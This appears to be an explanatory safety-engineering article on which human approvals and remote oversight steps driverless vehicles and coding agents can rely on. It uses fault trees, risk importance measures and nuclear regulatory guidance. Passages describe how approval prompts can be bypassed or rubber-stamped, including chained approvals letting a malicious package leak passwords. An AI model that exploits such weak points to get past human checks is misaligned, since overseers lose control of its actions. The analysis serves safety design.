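# Which human approvals and oversight steps an autonomous AI system can safely rely on

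## What people still do when a system runs itself

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Driverless taxis and trucks already use public roads in the United States. Software agents, which use a language model to pick each next step, edit code, run commands and change records for their users. People still take part while these systems run. In 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven driverless-vehicle companies, and all seven keep staff who help the vehicles from a distance, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. One of them, the trucking company Aurora (2026), compares these workers to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

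Engineers and lawmakers often say that an autonomous system has "a human in the loop", and often present this as a reason to think it safe, but the phrase covers very different jobs. The broader term *human action* includes anything a person does, or fails to do, while the system operates, such as approving an action, answering a question, or overriding, stopping or restarting the system.

### A taxi and a coding agent

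On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless taxi owned by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children on the opposite side of the road. The car's software sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the exchange. This is an example of *remote assistance*, in which a distant person gives information or advice to a vehicle whose software keeps driving.

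In an invented case, a programmer asks a coding agent to free space on a server. The agent lists the files and chooses a command that would delete a directory, which may hold the only copy of a live database. Before the command runs, the screen shows an *approval prompt*, a request for permission to take that particular action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses prompts like this. A setting called the permission mode determines when they appear. Certain actions are not automatically approved in any mode, but a user who has chosen to bypass permissions can also turn off the prompt for dangerous deletion commands.

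### Hazards, safeguards and safety cases

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car about to pull away while children cross the road, or a deletion command with access to a live database. The *hazardous outcome* is the event that does the damage, in these cases the collision or the loss of data. A *safeguard* is anything that makes this outcome less likely or less severe. A person can be a safeguard, and so can the car's own braking, a backup copy of the database, or a rule that blocks the command.

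A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each safeguard in it gets some *credit*, meaning a claimed reduction in risk. Suppose the argument for the coding agent is that it will rarely destroy a database because a programmer approves every deletion. The programmer's approval then gets credit, and somebody has to show that the programmer really does stop bad deletions. A backup is easier to check because engineers can restore it on a spare machine and see whether the data come back.

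### Six kinds of human action

**Approval before an action** starts with the system, which shows the programmer a proposed command to allow or refuse. There is no time limit, since the agent waits and the files stay unchanged. Some prompts also offer to stop asking, so that one approval covers later actions. Anthropic limits that offer to prompts that can display everything it would allow, and an approval to modify files lapses when the session ends. Vehicles use approvals as well. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, told Senator Markey that its remote staff can approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes and that may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour.

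**The human answers the system's question.** The system again starts the exchange, but it asks for information rather than permission. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, where the software asks which lane the cones are meant to close. The remote worker sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the car perceives, and can rewind the recording. In the most complex cases the worker can propose a path. The software can reject the worker's advice. Replies take "a matter of seconds" on average, Waymo wrote to Senator Markey in February 2026, and the software settles the vast majority of its requests before anyone has replied.

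Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one person for every 43 cars, a ratio that makes sense only because nobody watches the cars continuously. It is hard to judge from outside how heavily the cars rely on the staff's answers, because all seven companies that a senator's office asked declined to say how often their staff step in.

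In **monitoring with the power to override**, the system doesn't request input, so the person has to notice trouble and act unprompted. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel, in principle ready to take over. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts the timing from the investigators' report. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes and given the operator nothing to do. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying the pedestrian. The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about one human reaction time. The operator had been looking down and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The warning left practically no time to act, though someone watching the road might have had several seconds.

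As with an override, the person starts an **emergency stop** based on whatever they happen to see, and has only as long as the hazard takes to develop. But a stop gives the system no new direction. Whether it helps depends on whether the system has a *safe state*, a condition it can enter and stay in without unacceptable risk. For road vehicles this is called a *minimal risk condition*, and a car typically reaches it by pulling off to the side of the road. A car that halts in a fast lane has not reached it. A coding agent that its user kills halfway through a deletion may not be in a safe state either, since the surviving half of a database may be useless.

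People help an autonomous system recover after it stops. The system reports that it cannot continue, or staff notice that it has stopped, and how long they have to respond depends on where it is. After a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries, a remote worker called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training. Tesla lets its staff drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 mph. Roadside crews fetch cars that cannot go on. When a coding agent stops, a programmer restores the backup and restarts the task. Recovery deserves more scrutiny than it tends to get because it restarts a machine that had stopped.

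Companies also start reviews after the fact, working from recordings without a deadline set by the road or the server. Aurora records each remote session under the worker's own ID from the moment the worker opens the tool, and requires a safety analysis if a crash happens during a session. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. These reviews come too late to affect the event under study, so any protection they give applies to later trips.

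### A formal account

Chiodo and colleagues sort these arrangements more strictly, using computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. They model person and machine together as an *oracle machine*, a program *T* that at certain points sends a question *w* to an outside source, the oracle, and continues with the answer *f*(*w*). The designer writes *T* but must accept *f* as given, because the person supplies it. A question is a *real query* if the computation branches there and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The person can also write an emergency-stop symbol, which halts the machine immediately with no output, and such a halt is not counted among the possible outputs.

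The number of real queries then fixes the type:

- *Trivial monitoring* has none. The machine computes the same result whoever is watching, and the person can only let it finish or halt it. (Mathematically, the machine computes a total function.)
- An *endpoint action* has exactly one, at the very end, and the person's answer is the output. (A many-one reduction.)
- An *involved interaction* has more than one, possibly without limit. (A Turing reduction.)

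When a route planner shows the driver a single route to accept or reject, the driver's role is trivial monitoring. If it shows several routes, choosing one is an endpoint action. If it consults the driver throughout, starting with the decision of when and where to travel, the two are in an involved interaction.

For the coding agent, the classification depends on what it does after a refusal. If it quits, the prompt was trivial monitoring, no matter how many such prompts the programmer answered. If it looks for another way to free the space, the refusal changed the result and the query was real. The taxi's question about the bus was also real, at least if the car's movement counts as the output. The scheme fits some cases awkwardly. Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber car as trivial monitoring, but a driver who grabs the wheel decides where the car goes next, so the label fits only if a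 takeover counts as the end of the machine's computation.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interactions, which they think have the greatest potential for safety because each real query lets the person see into a process that would otherwise stay opaque. But their mathematics leaves out time. It treats the person as an oracle that always replies instantly, which no remote worker can do. They cover late warnings, fatigue and inattention in a separate list of failures, grouped by machine, workflow, interface, person and outside pressures. To judge whether a person will prevent a collision, a designer needs that list at least as much as the mathematics.

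### Why involve a person at all

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, list what software agents ask people for: missing information, approval of an irreversible action, a ruling between conflicting policies, credentials, a physical task, or acceptance of responsibility for a judgment that the system cannot make. Some of these requests are meant to prevent harm, because a person may notice something the system missed. Others obtain authority or a preference that only a particular person can provide, such as an owner's permission to delete data or a passenger's choice of destination. Others establish who will be responsible if something goes wrong.

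Human approval can serve to catch errors or to give consent. If the machine never made a mistake, nobody would need to check it for errors, but the owner would still have to consent to losing her data. Chiodo and colleagues similarly note that law or morality may require a person to decide a question even when a machine could apparently answer it.

A single approval can easily serve one purpose and fail the others. Suppose the programmer owns the database, reads the deletion command and clicks "allow" without realising that the directory is the live copy. Her approval fully authorises the deletion without preventing the harm. A colleague with no rights over the data couldn't have authorised it, but might have recognised the directory and prevented the harm by objecting. Zhu and Cai add that prompts can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered, and that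 people grow used to them and approve them without checking. Measurement is needed to establish how often people catch a real danger when asked for approval.

Responsibility can be entirely separate from the other roles people keep. Chiodo and colleagues report that after the Uber crash, criminal and civil liability fell on the operator, despite allegations that the company's technology was flawed and its safety culture poor. They borrow Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame and so shields the machine. They also argue that a single yes or no at the end makes it easy to say who decided, but gives that person little view of how the machine arrived at its proposal. Many exchanges along the way make the process easier to explain, but make it harder to tell whose contribution caused a failure. So the person whose approval makes blame easiest to assign may also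 have the least chance of spotting the danger.

### When the person is absent or wrong

People fail as safeguards in two basic ways. They can make an *error of omission*, by not acting or acting too late, or an *error of commission*, by acting wrongly, such as giving a false answer.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm and the car waits for the reply, according to the company's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026). At about 5 pm, requests began to come in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes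 or more. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the rest manually. Waymo notes that the total overstates how many cars were waiting for an answer, because it includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a Waymo count quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Still, the episode suggests that asking people more questions doesn't always make a system safer, because the system can get stuck waiting for an answer.

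Designers can decide in advance what a system does when nobody answers its request. Aurora requires its truck to stay safe in that case, for instance by pulling off the freeway. This requirement describes what the truck is designed to do and does not show that it always succeeds. Anthropic's Claude Code has a mode that automatically denies every permission prompt, so a command that needs a person's approval does not run when nobody is there to give it.

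A wrong answer is harder to design for. In Austin, the remote worker replied "No", and the taxi passed the school bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The worker had answered a question of fact, but the answer worked as permission to go. Waymo maintains that its software can refuse unsafe advice. Senator Markey's office thinks the incident casts doubt on that, which seems fair for this kind of question. Software can reject a proposed path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but here it would have needed the fact it was asking about to know that the answer was false. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

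Both cities had a human in the loop. To decide whether safety depends on that person, a designer also needs to know what happens if the person is absent or wrong.

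## When a human action counts as safety-critical

A human action is *safety-critical* if its absence, lateness or error can lead to a hazardous outcome that nothing else reliably prevents. Dispatching an empty taxi is not safety-critical if a wrong address would only waste a trip. If a deletion could be disastrous, approving it is safety-critical unless there is a good backup.

*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues) gives the usual definition of a safety-critical system as one whose failure, under certain conditions, can harm people or the environment. Applying this definition to a single human action takes more care, because people can fail in several ways and those failures can have opposite consequences.

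### Four questions about each action

A designer can ask, for any human action, what happens if the person doesn't take it, takes it late, gets it wrong, or takes it when it isn't needed.

These questions closely follow a list in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis that examines the commands passing between the parts of a system, including people. The handbook lists four ways a command can be unsafe: the controller does not give it; giving it does harm in that situation; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or, if it is continuous, it stops too soon or goes on too long. The handbook calls these categories provably complete. The designer's questions cover all four if an action taken too early counts as one that nothing yet called for, and if starting and stopping count as separate actions, as they do in the handbook's treatment of a brake command.

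One of the handbook's examples is a switch that lets a flight crew turn off the unit controlling an aircraft's wheel brakes. If the unit malfunctions and the crew leave it on, the aircraft may not slow down properly. If they turn it off while it is working normally, they lose the anti-skid function when they need it. They can also turn it off too early, before automatic braking has finished. Whether turning off the unit is dangerous depends on what the brakes are doing at the time, so the handbook requires analysts to include the situation in every unsafe command they list.

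The four questions apply to the Austin taxi that sent a worker a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. If no answer comes, the car waits. A late answer prolongs the wait and may have become false since the worker sent it. A wrong "yes" about a parked, empty bus delays the car needlessly, while a wrong "no" about a bus that is loading children sends the car past it. An unneeded answer matters only if the design lets workers volunteer advice or lets a reply take effect after the software has settled the question itself.

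*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for decisions that the machine makes. Its table combines the true state of the world, the machine's belief about it, and each option open to the machine. The description of the hazardous scenario then leaves out the belief, since it is only a possible cause. For example, a robot that continues at full speed towards an object will hit it whether or not the robot has detected it. This is good practice for human actions too. The dangerous event in Austin was the answer "no" while children were boarding. A poor picture, haste or a badly worded question could each produce that answer, and a designer who writes down only one of these causes may fix it and leave the others.

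Unneeded actions are easy to miss because they often look cautious. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there and risks being hit from behind, though that collision would be less severe than hitting a cyclist. A person who presses an emergency stop on a clear motorway creates the same danger. Hawkins and colleagues also count leaving things alone as a decision. An insulin pump that doesn't change its infusion rate while a patient's blood sugar rises can do serious harm.

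### Omission and commission

Missing and late actions are errors of omission, and wrong or unneeded ones are errors of commission. The distinction is important in the nuclear industry, where analysts estimate the chance of an accident by adding up the chances of each way it could happen. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Errors of Commission in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2000) says that an omission leaves a component or system in its existing state, while a commission makes something unavailable. The most significant commissions also worsen the accident, for example by disabling equipment that the operators need to control it.

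Preserving the existing state does little harm when a vehicle is parked at the kerb, but it keeps a moving car in motion. Ryan and colleagues point out that the automated system in the Uber test car had limited braking ability and relied on the driver to intervene. The driver intervened too late, which left the car on course. Her task was safety-critical because no other safeguard could be counted on to stop the car if she failed to act.

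Risk studies have paid more attention to errors of omission than to errors of commission, probably in part because omissions are easier to list. An analyst can suppose that the operator skips each step of a written procedure, but no document lists everything an operator might wrongly do. Podofillini, Dang and colleagues (2013), in *A pilot study for errors of commission for a boiling water reactor*, searched for errors of commission at a Swiss nuclear plant and estimated their probabilities partly from interviews with plant staff. The most important ones contributed about as much risk as the most important errors of omission. The study covers one plant and its probabilities rest on judgment, so the ratio can't be carried over to taxis or coding agents, but the result makes it hard to defend leaving errors of commission out of a risk study.

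### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The second half of the definition concerns what else would prevent the harm. Engineers often work this out with a *fault tree*, a diagram with the hazardous outcome at the top and its possible causes branching out below. The causes join at gates. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if everything beneath it has happened, while an OR gate does so if any one thing has. The branches end in *basic events*, which the analyst does not break down further. According to a glossary from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), these are typically either unavailable equipment, such as a broken pump, or human errors.

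A *cut set* is a set of basic events that together cause the outcome at the top. *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a help page from the software vendor PTC, explains that a cut set is a *minimal cut set* if removing any of its events leaves a set that is no longer a cut set. Under a single AND gate, the only cut set contains every event, while under a single OR gate, each event is a minimal cut set by itself.

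In a parachute example from the NRC's glossary, a jumper dies if both the main parachute and the reserve fail. Once the person has jumped, these two failures form the minimal cut set. Suppose one packer folded both parachutes and made the same mistake twice. If the analyst adds this mistake to the fault tree as a basic event, it forms a minimal cut set by itself, and the reserve gives no protection against it.

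A human action is safety-critical if an error in it is enough to cause harm once the dangerous situation has arisen. If the error causes harm only together with other failures, whether the action is safety-critical depends on how often those failures occur. According to the fault tree, an error that appears in no minimal cut set cannot contribute to the harm, but this gives little assurance if the analyst never considered the error. For example, a tree that includes unanswered questions but not false answers will not show the danger of a false answer.

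### Case A: a reviewer who can block commands

Suppose a coding agent issues 10 dangerous commands a year. It shows each command to a reviewer and runs it after a short delay unless the reviewer blocks it. The reviewer misses 10% of the dangerous ones. A separate program also checks the commands and misses 5%. An accident needs both to miss, so if their misses are independent, the yearly number of accidents is

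10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.05,

or one every 20 years on average. (The figures are invented, and assume that every dangerous command that gets through causes an accident.) If the reviewer never blocked anything, the figure would be 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, or one every two years.

The ratio of these two numbers is the reviewer's *risk achievement worth*:

risk achievement worth = risk if the safeguard always fails ÷ present risk = 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10.

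Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined risk achievement worth in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the NRC, to identify the features of a nuclear plant whose reliability most needs maintaining. They also defined risk reduction worth, to identify the improvements that would reduce risk most.

A high ratio means that a lot depends on the safeguard working. A low ratio is harder to interpret. *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows that the ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the safeguard's probability of failure. If a reviewer already misses 10% of dangerous commands, the present risk is at least a tenth of what it would be with no reviewer. The reviewer in case A has a ratio of 10, the maximum for someone who misses 10%.

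Classifying human actions by the ratio alone can therefore leave out unreliable reviewers. Vrbanić and colleagues mention an established nuclear guideline, NEI 00-04, that sets its threshold for safety significance at a ratio above 2. A reviewer who misses half the dangerous commands can't score above 2, and one who misses 90% scores at most about 1.1. The second reviewer's work is so poor that losing it would hardly make a difference, so it would not be classified as safety-significant, even if the safety case lists the review as important.

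Improving the reviewer can raise the ratio. If training halves the reviewer's misses to 5%, accidents fall to 0.025 a year and the ratio rises to 20. A second checking program that misses half of what reaches it would also cut accidents to 0.025 a year, but the reviewer's ratio would stay at 10. Vrbanić and colleagues find the same pattern in their own example and regard the rising ratio as a sign of over-reliance on one safeguard. That seems a good reason to prefer the second program when the costs are similar, though a trained reviewer is still better than an untrained one.

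Case A also shows how easily an omission becomes a commission. The agent acts unless somebody objects, so an inattentive reviewer fails by doing nothing. If the designers make the agent wait for approval instead, an absent reviewer is harmless because nothing runs. But if a present but inattentive reviewer approves the same 10% of dangerous commands that used to slip past, the accident rate is still 0.05. A designer who checked only for omissions would then wrongly conclude that safety does not depend on the reviewer.

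### Case B: a vehicle that asks questions

In case B, a driverless vehicle stops somewhere safe whenever it is unsure, and asks a remote worker a question. It does this 1,000 times a year. The worker answers 1% of the questions wrongly, the vehicle's own checks let 1% of the wrong answers through, and each wrong answer that gets through causes an accident:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year.

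The accident rate is twice that of case A, even though the vehicle stays where it is and no accident follows if nobody answers. A designer who considers only what happens when the worker is missing may therefore leave the worker out of the safety case.

The minimal cut set in case B consists of a question, a wrong answer and a failed check. It does not include an unanswered question. There would be 10 accidents a year if every answer were wrong, a ratio of 100, and none if every question went unanswered, a ratio of 0. A ratio below 1 means that the failure makes the system safer, which is odd for a safeguard. In this respect the worker is really a source of information that keeps the service running, rather than a safeguard. The vehicle's checks are the safeguard against the worker's mistakes.

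So hiring more staff to answer faster would not prevent the accidents in case B, and might add to them if haste produced more errors. Better pictures, better questions or stronger checks would help, as would software that asks less often, as long as it doesn't guess wrongly instead. False but plausible answers are the hardest to catch. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the prompt "erroneous but credible" to help analysts think of such failures in a machine's perception, and it applies just as well to a person's reply, such as the "no" in Austin.

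The calculation depends on the vehicle stopping somewhere safe. If it stops on a railway crossing, an unanswered question could be fatal. The cars that waited for replies at intersections during the San Francisco power cut faced a milder version of this problem.

### How reliable is "reliably"?

Cases A and B both contain another safeguard, and the definition leaves open whether that safeguard is reliable enough, which depends on what accident rate is acceptable. One test is to assume that the human action goes wrong in its most harmful way every time, calculate the accident rate, and compare it with the acceptable rate. The calculated rate is 0.5 accidents a year in case A and 10 a year in case B. If the owners of the database will tolerate one loss per century, or 0.01 a year, the program in case A is not good enough alone and the reviewer's action is safety-critical. The system misses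 that target even with the reviewer. If the database holds test data that somebody can rebuild in an afternoon, the owners may tolerate one loss a year, and the reviewer's action is then not safety-critical.

Unlike the ratio, a calculation like this shows the size of the risk. If the agent in case A issued one dangerous command per century instead of 10 a year, the reviewer's ratio would still be 10, but even without the reviewer there would be only one accident every 2,000 years.

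Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the chairman of the NRC, describes a scheme that counts equipment as highly significant if its ratio exceeds 100, or exceeds 2 when a second measure is also high enough. Other users chose other numbers, and the committee noted that nobody knew how these choices related to the actual frequency of reactor damage. It thought the best way to make decisions was to calculate their effect on that frequency directly, where possible. It also warned that an incomplete assessment of human performance distorts the measures. This is especially relevant to case B, where leaving out one kind of human error makes the calculated accident rate zero.

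### Rival criteria

There are simpler ways to decide which people matter for safety, and each has something to recommend it.

One criterion is **whether the person holds the controls**, which distinguishes a driver from a passenger. An auditor can usually check this from the design. The criterion also follows lines of authority, which matter for training and responsibility. It plays a part in the dispute over whether remote workers who advise driverless vehicles perform a safety function.

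Information can steer a machine as effectively as a command. The *STPA Handbook* distinguishes control from feedback, and says that control involves purposeful decisions and usually authority. But it tells beginners that confusing the two rarely affects the result, because a later step of the analysis looks at missing and delayed feedback and finds the same dangerous scenarios. That step also covers incorrect information, such as the false answer in Austin. Classifying an action only by who holds the controls leaves out this step.

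Ryan and colleagues analyse a medical tool that predicts whether a diabetic patient has a high or low risk of a complication such as a heart attack. The tool does not recommend treatments, and the clinician who decides what to do can ignore its prediction. Ryan and colleagues still hold that the tool contributes to the risk to the patient, since a false "low" could leave the patient untreated. By the same reasoning, a person who advises an AI system can contribute to risk even if the system is free to ignore the advice.

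Another criterion is **whether the system can proceed without the person**, but this confuses keeping a service running with keeping it safe. The agent in case A can proceed without its reviewer, which is why the reviewer's absence is dangerous. A vehicle might be unable to continue until somebody says which of two safe entrances a passenger prefers, but that choice doesn't affect safety. The criterion works better if "proceed" is replaced with "stay safe", but it is then a test for omission and misses case B.

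The broadest criterion is **whether the person's decision can cause harm**. It catches both cases, provided that a decision not to act counts as a decision. But almost any decision can cause harm if enough else goes wrong. The *STPA Handbook* deliberately accepts this when listing unsafe commands. It considers the worst case and keeps a command on the list even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work. This is sensible for a list of things to prevent, but as a test of which human actions safety depends on, it would include nearly everything. A designer who treats every click as critical cannot concentrate training, testing and staff where they matter.

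The definition at the start of this section combines this last criterion with a condition about the other safeguards. It is best to apply the two parts in order, first listing the harmful ways an action can go wrong, ignoring safeguards, and then asking whether anything else reliably prevents the harm. If somebody later removes a backup or loosens a check, the list stays the same and only the second step has to be repeated.

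The table applies all four criteria to the two cases and the question about the entrance, assuming people will tolerate at most 0.01 accidents a year.

| Criterion for "safety-critical" | Reviewer in case A | Remote worker in case B | Worker who names a safe entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the controls | Yes | No | No |
| System cannot proceed without the person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decision can cause harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a far-fetched case |
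| Can cause harm that nothing else reliably prevents | Yes | Yes | No |

### The same person in different settings

Whether a human action is safety-critical depends on the situation and the other safeguards, so it can't be determined from a job title such as "remote assistant" or "reviewer". In one shift, a remote worker may help a passenger find a lost phone, tell a car which lane some cones are closing, and answer a question about a school bus. A mistake about the phone is harmless. A mistake about the lane could be dangerous if the car can't detect for itself that the lane is blocked, and so could a wrong answer about the school bus, which the car may have no way to check.

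Whether an approval is safety-critical can depend on the setting, even when the same person sees the same prompt. A programmer's approval of a deletion is routine on a test server with a recent backup, but approving the same command is safety-critical on a live server whose backup is broken.

Whether an action counts as safety-critical also depends on which outcome the designer wants to prevent. Ryan and colleagues leave the emergency services out of their model of the Uber crash because ambulance crews have no role in preventing collisions. By the same reasoning, a remote worker who calls an ambulance after a crash is not performing a safety-critical action if the outcome to prevent is the collision, but may be if it is death from untreated injuries, since a late call could be fatal. Both choices are legitimate, but the designer has to state which one applies. Otherwise, two people who agree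 on all the facts can classify the same call differently.

### Minor actions that add up

A designer who classifies actions one at a time can misjudge their combined importance. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards listed this as the first limitation of importance measures, noting that a group of items may be significant even when each item in it is insignificant.

Case B shows how this can happen. Suppose the analyst sorts the 1,000 questions into 200 kinds, each of which comes up five times a year. If the worker always answered one kind wrongly, that kind would cause 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 accidents a year. The other 995 questions would still cause 0.0995, for a total of about 0.15 and a ratio of about 1.5. With a threshold of 2, the analyst could classify none of the 200 kinds as significant, even though together they account for every accident and have a joint ratio of 100. The results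 differ only because of how finely the analyst divided the work. It makes more sense to calculate one ratio for all the questions that the same staff answer through the same screen, since tiredness or a bad camera is likely to affect many kinds at once.

Small approvals can also combine into one large mistake. Suppose a coding agent asks a programmer for permission to install a package, then to read a file of passwords, then to open a network connection. Any one of these may be harmless, but together they could let a malicious package send the passwords to a stranger. The three mistaken approvals form one minimal cut set, meaning that all three are needed for the leak. If the programmer wrongly approves each request 5% of the time, independently, all three go through about once in 8,000 attempts. If her errors instead all come from the 5% of afternoons when she has stopped reading prompts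 and approves everything, all three go through about once in 20 attempts.

Ryan and colleagues describe how omissions built up more slowly in the data behind the diabetes tool. Many staff at different clinics filled in the patient records over the years, and the records of patients from more deprived backgrounds have more missing values. The tool may therefore perform worse for those patients. These omissions happened before anyone used the tool, so they are not human actions during its operation, but the same problem can arise when users update records during consultations. One blank field will rarely change a treatment, but repeatedly leaving the same field blank for the same group of patients can skew the predictions for all of them.

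## How safety rules in other fields classify human actions

Regulators and engineers in older industries use different tests to decide which human actions deserve close scrutiny. The US nuclear regulator mainly measures how much risk depends on the operator, while the regulator of medical devices considers how badly a mistake could hurt someone. Military engineers ask whether anyone could step in before harm occurs, and car engineers estimate how many drivers would manage to avoid harm. Designers may then have to do anything from filing a short note to running trials in a simulator.

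### How much risk depends on the operator

Companies that run nuclear plants sometimes ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to let operators do a normally automated task by hand, for example while equipment is broken. The NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (2007) sets out how closely its staff should examine such requests. They first calculate how much the whole change would add to the frequency of core damage, and normally refuse it if it would add too much. They then assess the human action separately, because equipment improvements in the same change can make it look harmless overall even if it includes a risky task for the operators.

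This assessment uses two measures. One is the ratio called risk achievement worth. The other is *Fussell-Vesely importance*:

Fussell-Vesely importance = risk from the cut sets that contain the failed action ÷ total risk.

The NRC included the second measure partly because it identifies unreliable people when the ratio does not. Every accident in case A includes a miss by the reviewer, so the reviewer's Fussell-Vesely importance is 1, the highest possible value, however poor the reviewer is. Using both measures also protects against bad estimates. If an analyst sets the error probability too high, the ratio comes out too low and the Fussell-Vesely importance too high, and staff use whichever measure gives the stricter result.

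The thresholds take account of the plant's overall risk. Level I, the strictest review, applies if failure of the action would raise the frequency of core damage to roughly once in 10,000 years of operation or more. Level II starts at roughly once in 100,000 years, and Level III covers everything below that. At a plant where the present frequency is once in 100,000 years, an action therefore falls in Level I if its failure would multiply that frequency by about 10, while at a plant ten times safer the multiple is about 100.

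Staff can then move an action up or down one level to account for factors the calculation may have missed. For instance, they check whether the operators are taking over from automation, have less time than before, or must work in noise or radiation. They assess actions that depend on each other as a group, so a plant can't make its operators' work look unimportant by dividing it into small pieces.

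For a Level I action, the NRC expects the plant to study past problems with similar tasks and to justify giving the job to a person. The plant must identify the signs operators use to know that the action is needed, that it has worked and that they can stop. It must also review staffing, displays, procedures and training, have more than one crew try the action, and monitor performance after the change. Level II covers similar topics in less depth and includes a realistic walkthrough with at least one actual crew. At Level III, NRC staff mostly confirm that the low classification is correct and that the plant still meets the regulations.

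The switch to recirculation usually belongs in Level I. After a pipe break in a pressurised-water reactor, emergency pumps inject water from a tank. Before the tank runs dry, operators have to realign the system so that it reuses the water that has escaped from the reactor. They can forget to do this or set the valves wrongly. The NRC describes one plant where the switch was partly automatic but still included more than 10 manual actions, starting when an alarm showed the tank was low.

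For temporary changes, the guidance instead multiplies the added yearly risk by the time the change will last. Suppose replacing an automatic valve with an operator adds 12 core-damage events per million years. Over one month, that adds a one-in-a-million probability of core damage, which falls in the middle one of the guidance's three risk regions. The NRC acknowledges that this method could allow a large increase in risk if it is brief enough. The same objection applies to letting a programmer turn off an agent's approval prompts because it is only for an afternoon.

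Since 2007 the NRC has widened the group of actions it considers important. Its *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the plan that staff follow when reviewing applications, also includes actions that a plant's design analyses specifically credit, whatever their calculated risk. This is sensible, because if a safety case relies on a person to prevent an accident, someone should check that person's task even if its calculated importance is low.

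### Whether there is enough time

An operator may know exactly what to do and still be too late. For actions that operators take during a fire outside the main control room, the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) compares the time people need with the time they have:

diagnosis time + implementation time ≤ time available.

The time available runs from the cue for the action to the moment harm would occur if nobody acted. Diagnosis includes the decision to act. Implementation includes fetching equipment, walking to the right place, and checking that the action worked.

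An action is *feasible* if people can complete it within the time available. It is *reliable* only if different crews can do so repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds in one of three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

Suppose the agent in case A waits 30 seconds before it runs a command, and a reviewer needs 25 seconds to understand the command and 10 seconds to block it. The reviewer's action is not feasible because it takes 35 seconds in total. A 60-second delay would make it feasible, but the designer could not call it reliable without knowing how often reviewers are reading something else when the command appears.

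Whether a human action is feasible depends heavily on which cue is supposed to prompt it. In the Uber crash, the driver could not feasibly have taken over if the cue was the car's warning, but may have been able to if the cue was the sight of the pedestrian. A designer who chooses the earlier cue is assuming that the person is paying attention continuously, and should say so in the safety case.

### Plants that need no operator to limit an accident

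Part 53, a newer set of US nuclear rules, classifies whole plants by whether they rely on people. Under Part 53, a *self-reliant-mitigation facility* is a plant that does not need its operators to limit an accident. The rules took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional route to a licence, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The five criteria appear in *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, in the US government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The plant must meet its safety limits without credited human action, and its risk assessment and analysis of safety functions must both support this. The plant must also not need important human actions as an extra layer of defence. Under the remaining, stricter criterion, it must respond to accidents using only features that credible "human errors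 of commission or omission" can't disable, and that don't credibly need manual operation when equipment fails.

Under that criterion, a designer can't ignore operators just because the plant can manage without them, since an operator who isn't needed can still turn off a pump. A similar rule for driverless vehicles would reject the vehicle in case B, which stays safe if nobody answers its questions but not if somebody answers them wrongly. Someone still has to decide which mistakes are "credible" and which are too far-fetched to count, and people may disagree.

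The classification determines which staffing rules apply. The section headings in Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 53* show ordinary rules on operators' licence applications, medical condition and examinations. A self-reliant plant instead follows the rules for "generally licensed reactor operators". Designers therefore have a practical reason to remove a plant's dependence on people, and the regulator should check carefully that they have.

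### How badly a mistake could hurt someone

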